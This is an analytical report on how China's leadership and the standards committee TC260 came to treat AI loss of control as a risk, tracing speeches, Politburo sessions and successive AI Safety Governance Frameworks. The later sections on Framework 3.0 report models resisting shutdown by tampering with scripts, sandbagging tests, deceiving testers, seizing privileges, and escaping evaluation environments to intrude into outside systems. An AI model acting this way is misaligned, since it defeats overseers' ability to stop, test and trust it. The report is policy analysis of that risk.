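Xi was replying to a letter in which Yao, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2024), described his work in scientific innovation and training talent and expressed his determination to contribute to China's rejuvenation. Xinhua's English report, *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), also presented the exchange as being about education and science. Yao did the same, telling reporters that he was "greatly inspired" and would go on nurturing top talent and promoting interdisciplinary work, according to Zhao's *President's reply seen as great honor for academic* (2024). He may have raised AI risk in a part of his letter that Xinhua left out, but nothing published suggests it. The exchange shows that Xi respected Yao, which would have made other officials more willing to hear him, but it does not show what Yao told them.

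The drafting calendar weakens the case further:

| Date | Drafting of the decision | Warnings and other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | Yao and Xue publish their paper on extreme risks; Chinese and foreign scientists meet in Oxford; Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | The Politburo decides to set up a drafting group; the Central Committee asks for suggestions | China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
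| December 2023 | The group holds its first meeting and starts writing | |
| March 2024 | | Scientists present the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials |
| May 2024 | The party sends out the draft for comment | The paper appears in *Science*; Chinese and American officials hold their first talks on AI |
| June 2024 | | Xi writes to Yao |
| Early July 2024 | | Yao, Zhou and others speak at the World AI Conference |
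| 15–18 July 2024 | The Central Committee discusses and adopts the decision | Xinhua publishes its article on AI agents |

The Shanghai speeches came about seven months after drafting began and two months after the draft went out for comment, so they could have affected the text only through a very late revision. More likely, the speeches and the clause both reflected a discussion under way since 2023. The letter to Yao also came after the May draft, so even if it had been about AI, it would be poor evidence of where the clause came from.

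The timing of the earlier warnings fits much better. Yao and Xue published their paper just before the Central Committee asked for suggestions, and the Beijing meeting took place while the group was writing. Xue advised the State Council and could have been among the scholars the party consulted in May, but this is speculation because Xi named none of them.

Officials were also hearing about these risks from other governments. Concordia AI thinks the American and Chinese delegations may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control at their May meeting, because the director of the American AI Safety Institute took part. Before the drafting group existed, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already warned of risks from AI that were "difficult to foresee" (难以预知) and called on countries to work together to prevent them.

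Experts may therefore have helped move an old government task up the party's agenda, but the party could have included the clause without them. ChatGPT and the new rules abroad are enough to explain why the party returned to the task in 2024, and they are the reasons given in its own study guide.

### What officials built afterwards

The first possible follow-up came within two months, when TC260 published its Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. China Media Project treated it as an early sign of what the oversight system would look like. The framework covers risks from biased output to an AI that competes with people for control, and sets out tasks for developers and users. But TC260 presented it as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 initiative, not the plenum decision, and China Media Project called it closer to a roadmap, or even a wish list, than to a law.

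Local governments acted on AI safety at about the same time, though not always because of the plenum. Shanghai launched its AI safety laboratory a week before the Central Committee met. On 26 July, Beijing's city government released an AI plan with a paragraph on safety that called for testing standards, tests of ethical alignment and a system for risk warnings. This was only five days after the party published Xi's explanation, so officials had probably already written most of the plan.

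By January 2025 Concordia AI was sure that the party would carry out the clause in some form but could not tell how. One open question was whether the clause would lead to a national AI law. The State Council had listed such a law as "under preparation" in May 2024, but in July an official at the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move slowly and that they preferred to apply existing rules or pass smaller measures. Work on standards moved faster, and in January 2025 TC260 published a draft list of standards it might write, including some on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

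Many foreign observers had expected the clause to lead to a Chinese AI safety institute that would test frontier models domestically. CnAISDA, which came a month later, did not fit that description. AI Frontiers called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

The later additions include the amended Cybersecurity Law, the guideline on ethics reviews and two more editions of the Framework. These measures make oversight broader than in July 2024, but it is hard to tell which of them resulted from the clause. Regulators had already been working on ethics reviews and technical standards, and might have gone ahead without it.

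CAICT researchers wrote in a January 2026 report that AI safety defences were still exploratory, that testing was getting harder and that traditional management methods did not fit the new risks well. More than two years after the plenum, China still has no comprehensive AI law.

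## What have Xi Jinping and the Politburo said about AI risk?

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the plenum, Xi told the Politburo (the party's 24 most senior officials) that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for a system to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. In July 2026 he said in public that people must keep improving their measures against loss of control.

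Officials across China study what Xi says for signs of what he wants. But his 2025 remarks should be read cautiously, because he made them at a closed study session and the public has only a short official summary.

### How a study session works

Hu Jintao set up the Politburo's collective study sessions soon after he became party leader in 2002, and used them to consolidate his power and promote his priorities. Under Xi, the Politburo has held one roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At each session, an expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech.

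The subject of a Politburo lecture reflects the leader's priorities. Party staff choose the lecturer and work with them until the lecture fits those priorities. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reports that a professor who taught the Politburo about historical materialism in 2013 took more than three months to prepare. A lecturer may have up to three dress rehearsals. A scientist has little chance of surprising Xi with a new danger, since party staff will already have heard the lecture.

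Xi generally uses a Politburo study session to settle and publicise a view he already holds. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing about the April 2025 session in DigiChina's *Forum*, saw the sessions as a chance for experts to inform the leaders and for Xi to show industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. Action sometimes follows a session. The industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in its 2021 guidance on the technology, and the party removed nine generals five months after a July 2023 session on military governance. Neither case proves that the session caused the action, but officials have good reason to read the summaries of the sessions closely.

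About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), a briefing from the research consultancy Trivium China.

### What Xinhua leaves out

Xinhua's readout of a Politburo study session reports in a sentence or two who gave the lecture, and summarises Xi's speech. Xinhua doesn't publish the lecture, the slides or the members' questions. The party occasionally publishes Xi's full speech months later, which shows what the summary omitted.

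The Politburo held a study session on "future industries" on 30 January 2026. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the lecture. He had warned about CBRN misuse the previous July. According to the readout, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi told officials to "guard against related risks". The readout did not specify the risks. About four months later, the party journal *Qiushi* printed the full speech, in which Xi asked for a system of monitoring, warning and emergency response to deal with new risks "such as technology escaping control (技术失控), ethical lapses and abuse of data".

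Xinhua had reduced all of this to two words, "related risks". The editors may have been short of space, since the passage was one sentence in a long speech on industrial policy. Xi was also talking about several technologies at once, including quantum computing, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. But because a summary can leave out such details, Xi may have mentioned loss of control in April 2025 even though the published summary does not.

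### Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025

The Politburo has held two study sessions devoted to AI. Gao Wen taught the first on 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council published its AI development plan. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the leaders wanted to make clear how officials should carry out the plan.

Zheng Nanning taught the second session in April 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released models that drew attention around the world. Party staff may have begun preparing the session three months earlier, when DeepSeek was in the news, but this is only a guess. Both sessions came roughly two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough, the first after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the second after the release of ChatGPT.

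| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Background | The 2017 AI development plan | DeepSeek's models; American controls on chip exports |
| China's position | Weak in basic research, strong in data and market size | Much the same, with more on using AI in scientific research |
| Practical use | AI research should respond to needs and problems | "Application-oriented" development, in the headline |
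| Risk | AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" | The same slogan, "unprecedented" risks, and a call for monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | No comparable passage | A paragraph on global rules and help for developing countries |

Zheng is a former president of his university and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He earned his doctorate in Japan in the early 1980s and became known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, the study of how machines recognise images and other regularities in data. He has since worked on robotics and industrial automation and led the creation of one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI. His interests closely matched those of government officials, who wanted AI in factories and robots and more people trained to build it.

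ChinaTalk's writer was encouraged by Xi's choice of lecturers, arguing that both had spoken about risk and so looked more like Bengio and Hinton than like Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic of such fears. Gao's paper on the dangers of AGI doesn't support this very well, because it came out more than two years after his lecture. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology had caused disasters before, but many people with no particular fear of advanced AI would say the same. He had also named giving machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect" as one of the field's three great challenges, treating machine consciousness as a research goal, whereas Gao and his co-authors saw it as a reason to expect disobedience.

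Helen Toner of CSET drew almost the opposite conclusion. She took the choice of a specialist in older branches of machine learning as a sign that the leaders were not especially interested in the newest models. Her view fits better with what Zheng had said in public by April 2025. But the organisers may just have wanted an eminent engineer whom the party trusted, in which case neither conclusion follows.

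### How much of the 2025 session was about risk?

The official subject was "strengthening the development and regulation" of AI, as Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) rendered it. Regulation received far less than half of the summary. In the Chinese text reproduced in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xinhua divided Xi's speech into six paragraphs:

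| Paragraph | What Xi talked about | Share of Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's strategic importance, China's progress and weaknesses, the need for better regulation | 25% |
| 2 | Basic research, high-end chips, basic software, AI in science | 15% |
| 3 | Data, industry, applications, computing power | 16% |
| 4 | Tax, procurement, finance, education, talent | 16% |
| 5 | Risk, laws, ethics, emergency response | 13% |
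| 6 | International cooperation and global rules | 15% |

The paragraph on risk is the shortest. Most of the rest is about making China stronger in AI and less dependent on other countries. Xi wanted researchers to concentrate on chips and basic software and build them into an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) system, where "controllable" refers to reliance on foreign suppliers. Three paragraphs later he used the word more vaguely about the technology, saying that AI itself should be "safe, reliable and controllable".

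Triolo thought the passage on chips was a direct response to American export policy, which Chinese leaders probably saw as a threat to their whole position in AI. The independent researcher Kristy Loke focused on applications, and thought the leadership believed China could win by using AI across the economy, without needing to race towards AGI. Leaders who believe this have less reason to discuss AGI's dangers. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute cautioned against taking this interpretation too far. She thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

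Safety also received more attention, by the party's standards, than a simple count suggests. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in the same forum that documents at this level often give safety only a sentence or two, so a whole paragraph was unusual.

### "Unprecedented" risks

In that paragraph, Xi said AI brought development opportunities that were 前所未有 ("never before seen") and risks and challenges that were 前所未遇 ("never before encountered"). Translators use "unprecedented" for both phrases. According to Wagner and Zhou, China's leaders had never before described AI risks that way.

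"Unprecedented" means that the risks are new, but it doesn't specify how large they are or what causes them. It could describe a wave of fraud using cloned voices or an AI system that copied itself to servers around the world. Xi could have used much stronger language if he had wanted to alarm his audience. He called both the risks and the opportunities unprecedented in the same sentence, and did not say that the risks outweighed the opportunities.

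Still, the phrase was not accidental. Three months later, the World AI Conference released *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which opens with the same pairing of opportunities and risks.

Xi and another senior leader had already made fairly strong statements to foreigners. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's top seven officials and a deputy head of the group that drafted the plenum decision, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about "reckless competition among countries" in AI. MIRI quotes him as saying it would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Both men were talking about states that might use AI recklessly. At the April session, Xi was instead addressing China's own leadership about what China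 should build at home.

### Where the emergency-response phrase came from

Xi's most concrete request was for a system of "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). For AI, monitoring would presumably mean checking what models can do and how they behave. Someone would have to warn others when the results looked dangerous, and someone else would need the power to respond, for example by withdrawing a model. The summary does not specify who would do this or what would count as an emergency.

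Wagner and Zhou found no earlier use of the exact phrase, but they traced the idea to the 2021 ethical norms from Xue's committee and to the revised National Emergency Response Plan. The revised plan, which covers disasters, accidents and other crises, came out in February 2025, two months before the session.

China's diplomats had used similar language. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, spoke at the same Security Council briefing as Zeng Yi. He compared ungoverned AI to "a runaway wild horse" and asked countries to set up "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He wanted to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", a clearer statement of purpose than Xi would give in 2025.

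ChinaTalk's writer also heard an echo of CnAISDA's call, at its launch in February 2025, for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might be catastrophic. The writer concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top". Xue did have access to top leaders, having lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management.

That lecture can support either of two explanations. Xue might have encouraged officials to treat AI as something that needs emergency planning, or Chinese officials may just ask for monitoring, warning and response whenever they think about a large hazard. The second is simpler. The plenum had already placed AI in the same article as disaster relief, and the February plan had applied similar mechanisms to AI before Xi spoke. The phrase is also much less demanding than CnAISDA's, since it mentions no threshold.

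The idea did reach technical documents. By late 2025 Concordia AI was covering an emergency-response standard for AI in *AI Safety in China #23*.

### Continuity or a marked shift?

Foreign specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Toner was struck by how closely the summary followed earlier party messages, even though the technology had changed enormously. Xi did not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. Toner thought the leaders were aware of these developments, since regulators were writing standards for generative AI, but that they did not want to emphasise them, at least when speaking to outsiders.

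Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the remarks on risk stood out sharply from the rest, calling them Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date." He expected regulators to act soon. He also saw the remarks as a sign that CnAISDA was gaining influence, partly because Xi used the language of public goods. For the reasons given earlier, that language is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence.

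Wagner and Zhou took a position between the two. They thought Xi had emphasized existing priorities more strongly without changing them, and had not specified which risks he meant. They considered it plausible but unconfirmed that frontier risks came up at the session. They also doubted that the speech would speed up rule-making much, because the standards bodies already had detailed plans.

Toner and Singer were partly answering different questions. Toner compared how the party described the technology, which had hardly changed, while Singer compared how it described the danger, which had changed. They disagree more about what the new wording meant for policy, and later events best fit Wagner and Zhou's interpretation. TC260 published Framework 2.0 in September and the legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October, so regulators acted within six months, as Singer had expected.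 But the Framework was non-binding, and TC260 had already been working on frontier risks before the session.

The January 2026 speech is a reason to be careful with Toner's evidence, which is largely the absence of certain words. Xinhua's editors removed "technology escaping control", and they could also have removed a reference to agents or AGI. This doesn't affect her narrower claim about what the leadership chose to tell the public.

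### What Zheng said three months later

In July 2025 Zheng gave a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of it was about a shift from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" systems, which understand a goal, make a plan and work with other AI agents. One slide was about safety and governance. According to Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference's opening ceremony, Zheng argued that AI was already showing it could improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make the systems harder to explain.

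Zheng, who had just briefed the Politburo, was making the argument about recursive self-improvement that Gao and his colleagues had made in 2021. His keynote does not show that China's top leaders heard the same warning in April, because he gave it three months later to a different audience. Concordia AI knew of no earlier occasion on which he had spoken publicly about frontier safety. He may have come to the subject after April, and may even have felt freer to raise it because Xi had called AI's risks unprecedented.

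Even if Zheng already feared self-improving AI in April, the party staff who worked on his lecture could have cut the passage or made it more cautious. Safety took up one slide of his keynote at a public conference, so it could easily have taken up less of a lecture written around Xi's interests. The keynote makes it only somewhat more likely that self-improvement came up at the session.

### Li Qiang's warning in Dalian

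Li Qiang, the premier and the party's second-ranking official, had said at the same Shanghai conference that humanity should always control AI. Officials did not publish his full remarks. Xi presented AI as an opportunity when he met President Donald Trump that autumn, saying the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in it.

Li was much more direct on 24 June 2026, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian. He told business leaders and foreign officials that technology had never advanced so fast but that "the risk of uncontrollability is notably rising". After describing AI's breakthroughs, he said that "the risks of losing control and ethical lapses are also mounting" and that without suitable governance "the fallout could be severe". These quotations are from the Foreign Ministry's English text, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang* (Li, 2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper,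 put the point more sharply in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*, reporting that he had warned the world risked "losing control" if governments regulated too slowly.

Li mentioned the risk of losing control in a few sentences of a long speech about innovation and Chinese growth, without saying what would escape control or how. He immediately followed the warning with a complaint about "technological walls, barriers and blockades", and proposed more international cooperation to address both problems. The warning also helped him, as China's premier, argue against American export controls.

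Li probably took this wording from Xi, who had used it about future technologies in general, and applied it to AI. Xi's list of risks in his January speech begins with loss of control and ethical lapses, in the same order, and *Qiushi* printed the speech about three weeks before Li went to Dalian.

### Xi's speeches of July 2026

Two weeks later, on 8 July, Xi raised the subject himself in a speech to the country's leading scientists in Beijing, at a meeting that combined the national science awards with the assemblies of the two main academies (Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation*, 2026). He was mostly upbeat, but he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The words "increasingly apparent"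 were new, but Zheng and Yu had both used the image of a double-edged sword before him, and it is too common to be a sign of their influence.

Nine days later Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, his first appearance there in person. This time the government published the whole text in Chinese and English, so readers did not have to rely on a summary. Near the beginning he asked four questions. The English version compresses them, and the official bilingual text allows a closer translation:

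| Official English | Closer to the Chinese | Xi's nearest answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How to get along with thinking machines?" | When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them? | AI should be a "trusted tool" that is always under human control |
| "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" | When algorithms take part in decisions, how can people ensure anquan? | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
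| "How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?" | When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up? | Values common to humanity should shape AI; oversight should be more precise |
| "How to realize AI for all when the divide keeps widening?" | When the gap keeps growing, how can everyone benefit? | Open source, training places and a new cooperation organisation in Shanghai |

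Xi did not answer the questions one by one, so the last column is an interpretation. The first question is the most surprising from a head of state, because it treats AI as something that people will have to live alongside. His answer fits awkwardly with it, because he returned to the party's usual position that humans stay in charge, which treats AI as a tool. Zeng's "harmonious symbiosis" is an attempt to answer the same question.

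The second and third questions are about familiar problems, such as biased automated decisions and rules that lag behind technology. Xi gave the most practical attention to the fourth, which is about inequality between countries. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them, but made no comparable promise on safety.

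### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Risk was the second of the four main points in the Shanghai speech. Xi asked for laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, using almost the same phrase as in April 2025 and January 2026. He gave a different reason for the system each time:

| Occasion | What the system is for |
|---|---|
| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | To ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" |
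| Politburo session on future industries, January 2026 | To deal with new risks such as technology escaping control, ethical lapses and abuse of data |
| World AI Conference, July 2026 | To prevent abuse and malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control" |

Xi went further at the end of the speech. In the official English version, he said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控) because AI is advancing at a staggering speed. The Chinese sentence links the two more closely, in the form "the more AI races ahead, the more promptly people must improve the measures". Zheng had also argued, a year before, that faster progress makes precautions more urgent.

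Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. He may have raised it earlier, since outsiders had seen only summaries of his previous major speeches on AI. Some of the apparent change since 2025 may therefore come from what the government chose to publish. But officials also chose to translate this remark and publish it in full, and Xi made it to an international audience.

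Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Xi now put it second and distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones (内生和衍生风险), terms that TC260 also uses to sort AI risks in its Frameworks. Arcesati thought that "inherent" might reflect worries about flaws in the models' design. Lu suggested that China's improving models had given the leadership another motive, because a country whose models are near the frontier has to show foreign governments and customers that it takes their concerns seriously.

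Xi gave no sign of wanting to slow AI development. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", a more optimistic image than Zhang Jun's runaway horse. His first point encouraged open source, and he did not mention pauses, red lines or extinction, all of which Chinese scientists had raised by then. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium still expected regulators to respond with more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish.

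It is also unclear whose control Xi had in mind. Arcesati noted that an essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power. She was not convinced that the leaders were worried about alignment in the way that foreign safety researchers are. In September, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) tied China's pursuit of AI to the need to preserve the party's control, and the minister of state security listed threats to the political regime among AI's six main risks, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Xi's sentence about forestalling loss of control is compatible with all of these concerns. A regulator could cite it to justify testing whether a model resists being shut down, or closer political supervision of what the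 model tells its users.

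## How did loss of control enter the AI Safety Governance Frameworks?

TC260 warned that AI might take control from people almost two years before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control. In Framework 1.0, published in September 2024, the warning was the last item in the list of risks. A year later the committee made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles, and in September 2026 it added examples of models that had already evaded their controls.

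In one way, the Frameworks are better evidence than leaders' speeches, because TC260 pairs risks with measures against them. Writing a measure that a developer could carry out takes more thought than writing a warning, so the measures are a better sign of how far the committee had worked through the problem.

### One sentence in Framework 1.0

In Framework 1.0, TC260 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The last item in the second group is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It is listed under ethics, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. In the official English text, TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

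The English text says flatly that "there is a risk" of this. In The Straits Times's more cautious version, the committee said only that it could not rule the scenario out. The matching passage in Framework 2.0 is equally cautious, so the newspaper's version is probably closer to what the drafters meant.

A table at the back of Framework 1.0 matches each risk to its remedies. The only technical measure it lists for uncontrollable AI is to have efficient emergency controls for AI used by government departments, in critical infrastructure or in areas that directly affect public safety. It lists the same measure for disruption of the social order. Such controls make sense for a faulty system in a power station, but would do little about an AI that had copied itself to rented servers, since those servers might not belong to any of these sectors.

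Other parts of 1.0 are relevant to control, although TC260 did not connect them to the extreme case:

- Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident.
- Developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version.
- Officials should register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold.
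- Officials should write emergency plans for AI incidents and hold drills.

The registration proposal was the closest to a rule for frontier models, because a system's capability alone could trigger registration. But the committee gave no figure for the threshold.

TC260 had thought harder about weapons. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. To address this danger, it told developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and to get better at tracing what their systems are used for, though neither is easy.

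None of the four governance principles in Framework 1.0 is about loss of control. Under the first, the authorities would act promptly on risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. The committee did not mention risks to humanity in that principle.

### What Framework 2.0 added

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface attributes the revision to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", such as reasoning models and efficient open models that are cheap to run. Version 2.0 kept the four existing principles and added a fifth, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"), which was the first to mention loss of control.

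The committee also changed the extreme case so that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then start to acquire resources and copy itself. Regulators who expect gradual progress and wait for early signs of trouble might have no time to react to such a leap. The idea resembles the intelligence explosion in the 2021 paper by Liu, Gao and their colleagues, although the quoted passage doesn't explain what would cause the leap.

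TC260 also moved the scenario from the application risks to a new third group, the "derivative" or "secondary" risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this group as the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and ethical concerns. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says 1.0 has the same three groups, but 1.0 has only two.

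The new position did not make loss of control a top priority. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and expected control of politically sensitive content to remain the main driver of binding rules.

### Weapons knowledge and open models

The explanation in the passage on weapons changed more than the remedy. In the new explanation, models absorb weapons theory from broad training data. Sheehan and Singer called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in "dual-use" knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses.

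One countermeasure they cite is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which TC260 had already recommended in almost the same words in version 1.0. The new explanation makes this remedy look weaker. If a model can learn the theory from ordinary chemistry and biology texts, excluding obviously sensitive documents removes only some of the material it could learn from, and doesn't affect what it finds online later.

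Framework 2.0 gave open-weight models much more attention than 1.0 had. Sheehan and Singer considered it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. They describe two risks. Flaws in a base model can spread to everything other developers build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". TC260 had raised the first risk in 1.0, in an item on the reuse of foundation models, but not the second.

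The proposed remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying. It could help companies that build on a flawed model, but it would not stop criminals from misusing a working model they had already downloaded.

### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Version 2.0 had more specific remedies for loss of control itself. TC260 put human control first in a new appendix on the fundamental principles of trustworthy AI. The appendix said developers should build a human control system into the critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control".

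These terms suggest two different safeguards. A circuit breaker would stop a system automatically when some measurement passed a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. One-click control would let a person stop the system immediately. An electricity company could use both on an AI system that manages its network. The breaker might trip if the system issued an abnormal number of commands, and an operator who noticed other, stranger behavior could press the button.

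Both safeguards depend on conditions that would not hold in the extreme case. Someone must choose the right measurement in advance, and the system must be unable to interfere with either mechanism. The safeguards also work only on copies that someone is monitoring, and the developer of an open-weight model has no button to stop copies on other people's computers.

Even so, this was an advance on version 1.0, because a company could install a stop mechanism and a regulator could test it without either having to decide whether AI will ever become self-aware.

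### Grading a hypothetical system

In version 2.0, TC260 also introduced a method for grading risks by application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

Suppose an electricity company adopts a language model and gradually gives it more to do. The levels in the last column are illustrative, because Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as fairly high-level and TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt it.

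| What the system does | Application scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds passages in repair manuals | Office support | Answers questions and takes no action | 40 engineers at one depot | Low |
| Recommends how to reroute power after a fault | Critical infrastructure | Plans several steps, but an engineer approves each one | One city | Considerable |
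| Reroutes power itself | Critical infrastructure | Plans and acts without approval | A whole province | Major or extremely serious |

The company might use the same model in all three rows, but the grade rises because the setting becomes more dangerous, the system does more without human involvement, and a mistake would affect more people. This approach suits an energy regulator, who wants to know what could go wrong on the network and has little reason to regulate a program that searches manuals.

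Grading AI systems by intelligence, scale and scenario fits frontier risk less well. Suppose a developer is internally testing its newly trained, most capable model, with twenty staff and no customers. The level of intelligence is very high, but the scale is tiny and the scenario is ordinary research. A regulator who averaged the three factors might grade the risk as moderate, while one who went by the highest factor might grade it as extremely serious. The rule for combining the factors therefore matters a great deal for the systems that worry Yao and Zeng, which could cause harm before anyone releases them.

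The registration threshold in 1.0 would have handled this case better, because it did not depend on how many people used the system. In 3.0, TC260 kept the same three factors and added the word 等 ("and so on"), which allows for other factors.

### What Framework 3.0 changed

In a new passage in the preface to 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI had already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It called for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction would go beyond what humans can anticipate and control.

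The English summary above Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, weakens the framework's warning to say that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend". The Chinese verb, 已显现出, means that the trend has already appeared. The committee was uncertain only about where it would lead.

The passage closely resembles Zheng Nanning's July 2025 keynote, which also moves from self-improvement to the limits of human control. Xue had also warned about self-improvement in the *People's Daily* about six weeks before 3.0 came out. The drafters may have drawn on either of them, but many people in China and abroad were making the same argument by then, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they did.

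The change in the list of risks may be more important in practice. Version 1.0 listed an AI acquiring outside resources on its own as a future possibility, alongside self-awareness. In 3.0, TC260 listed similar behaviour among the flaws of models, a few lines below "hallucination". It wrote that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system privileges and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. Such a model may even deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

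In this version, the model breaks a rule because doing so helps it finish the job, which requires neither consciousness nor a sudden leap in intelligence. Bostrom's argument about why capable agents gather resources has the same structure, but by 2026 the drafters could point to reported cases instead of relying on philosophy.

In a box beside the passage, TC260 lists some of those cases, including models that tampered with a shutdown script, models that deliberately did badly in tests, and models that, to get better test scores, exploited weaknesses in the test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 did not name the models, but the last description fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3,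 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute the following month, so Chinese officials could not treat the problem as purely American.

TC260 concluded that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. Without reliable tests, a developer can't know whether the stop mechanisms recommended in Framework 2.0 would work.

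### Agents move to the centre

AI agents account for much of the new material in 3.0. The committee gave them their own category of application risk, with four parts:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone might steal an agent's credentials, or its owner might give it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** An agent might misunderstand its instructions, or an attacker might replace its goal.
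- **Use of tools.** An attacker might take over a tool the agent relies on, or feed it false results.
- **Memory.** Stored information might become distorted, or an outsider might corrupt or steal it.

Most of these are familiar cybersecurity problems, and several involve a human attacker. A separate item on cyberattacks is closer to what the scientists fear. An agent with a legitimate task might break the rules, decide on its own to attack, and carry out the attack. For example, an agent told to fetch a file outside its permissions might break into the server. TC260 thought that in serious cases this could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

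An appendix sets out a risk-management framework for agents. It is nine pages long in Chinese, compared with three for the grading principles and two for the principles of trustworthy AI.

The fifth governance principle kept its title, but it now begins with "prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behaviour" and ends with Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. The first principle also adds human survival and development to the list of things that the authorities should act promptly to protect. In version 1.0, that list included only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

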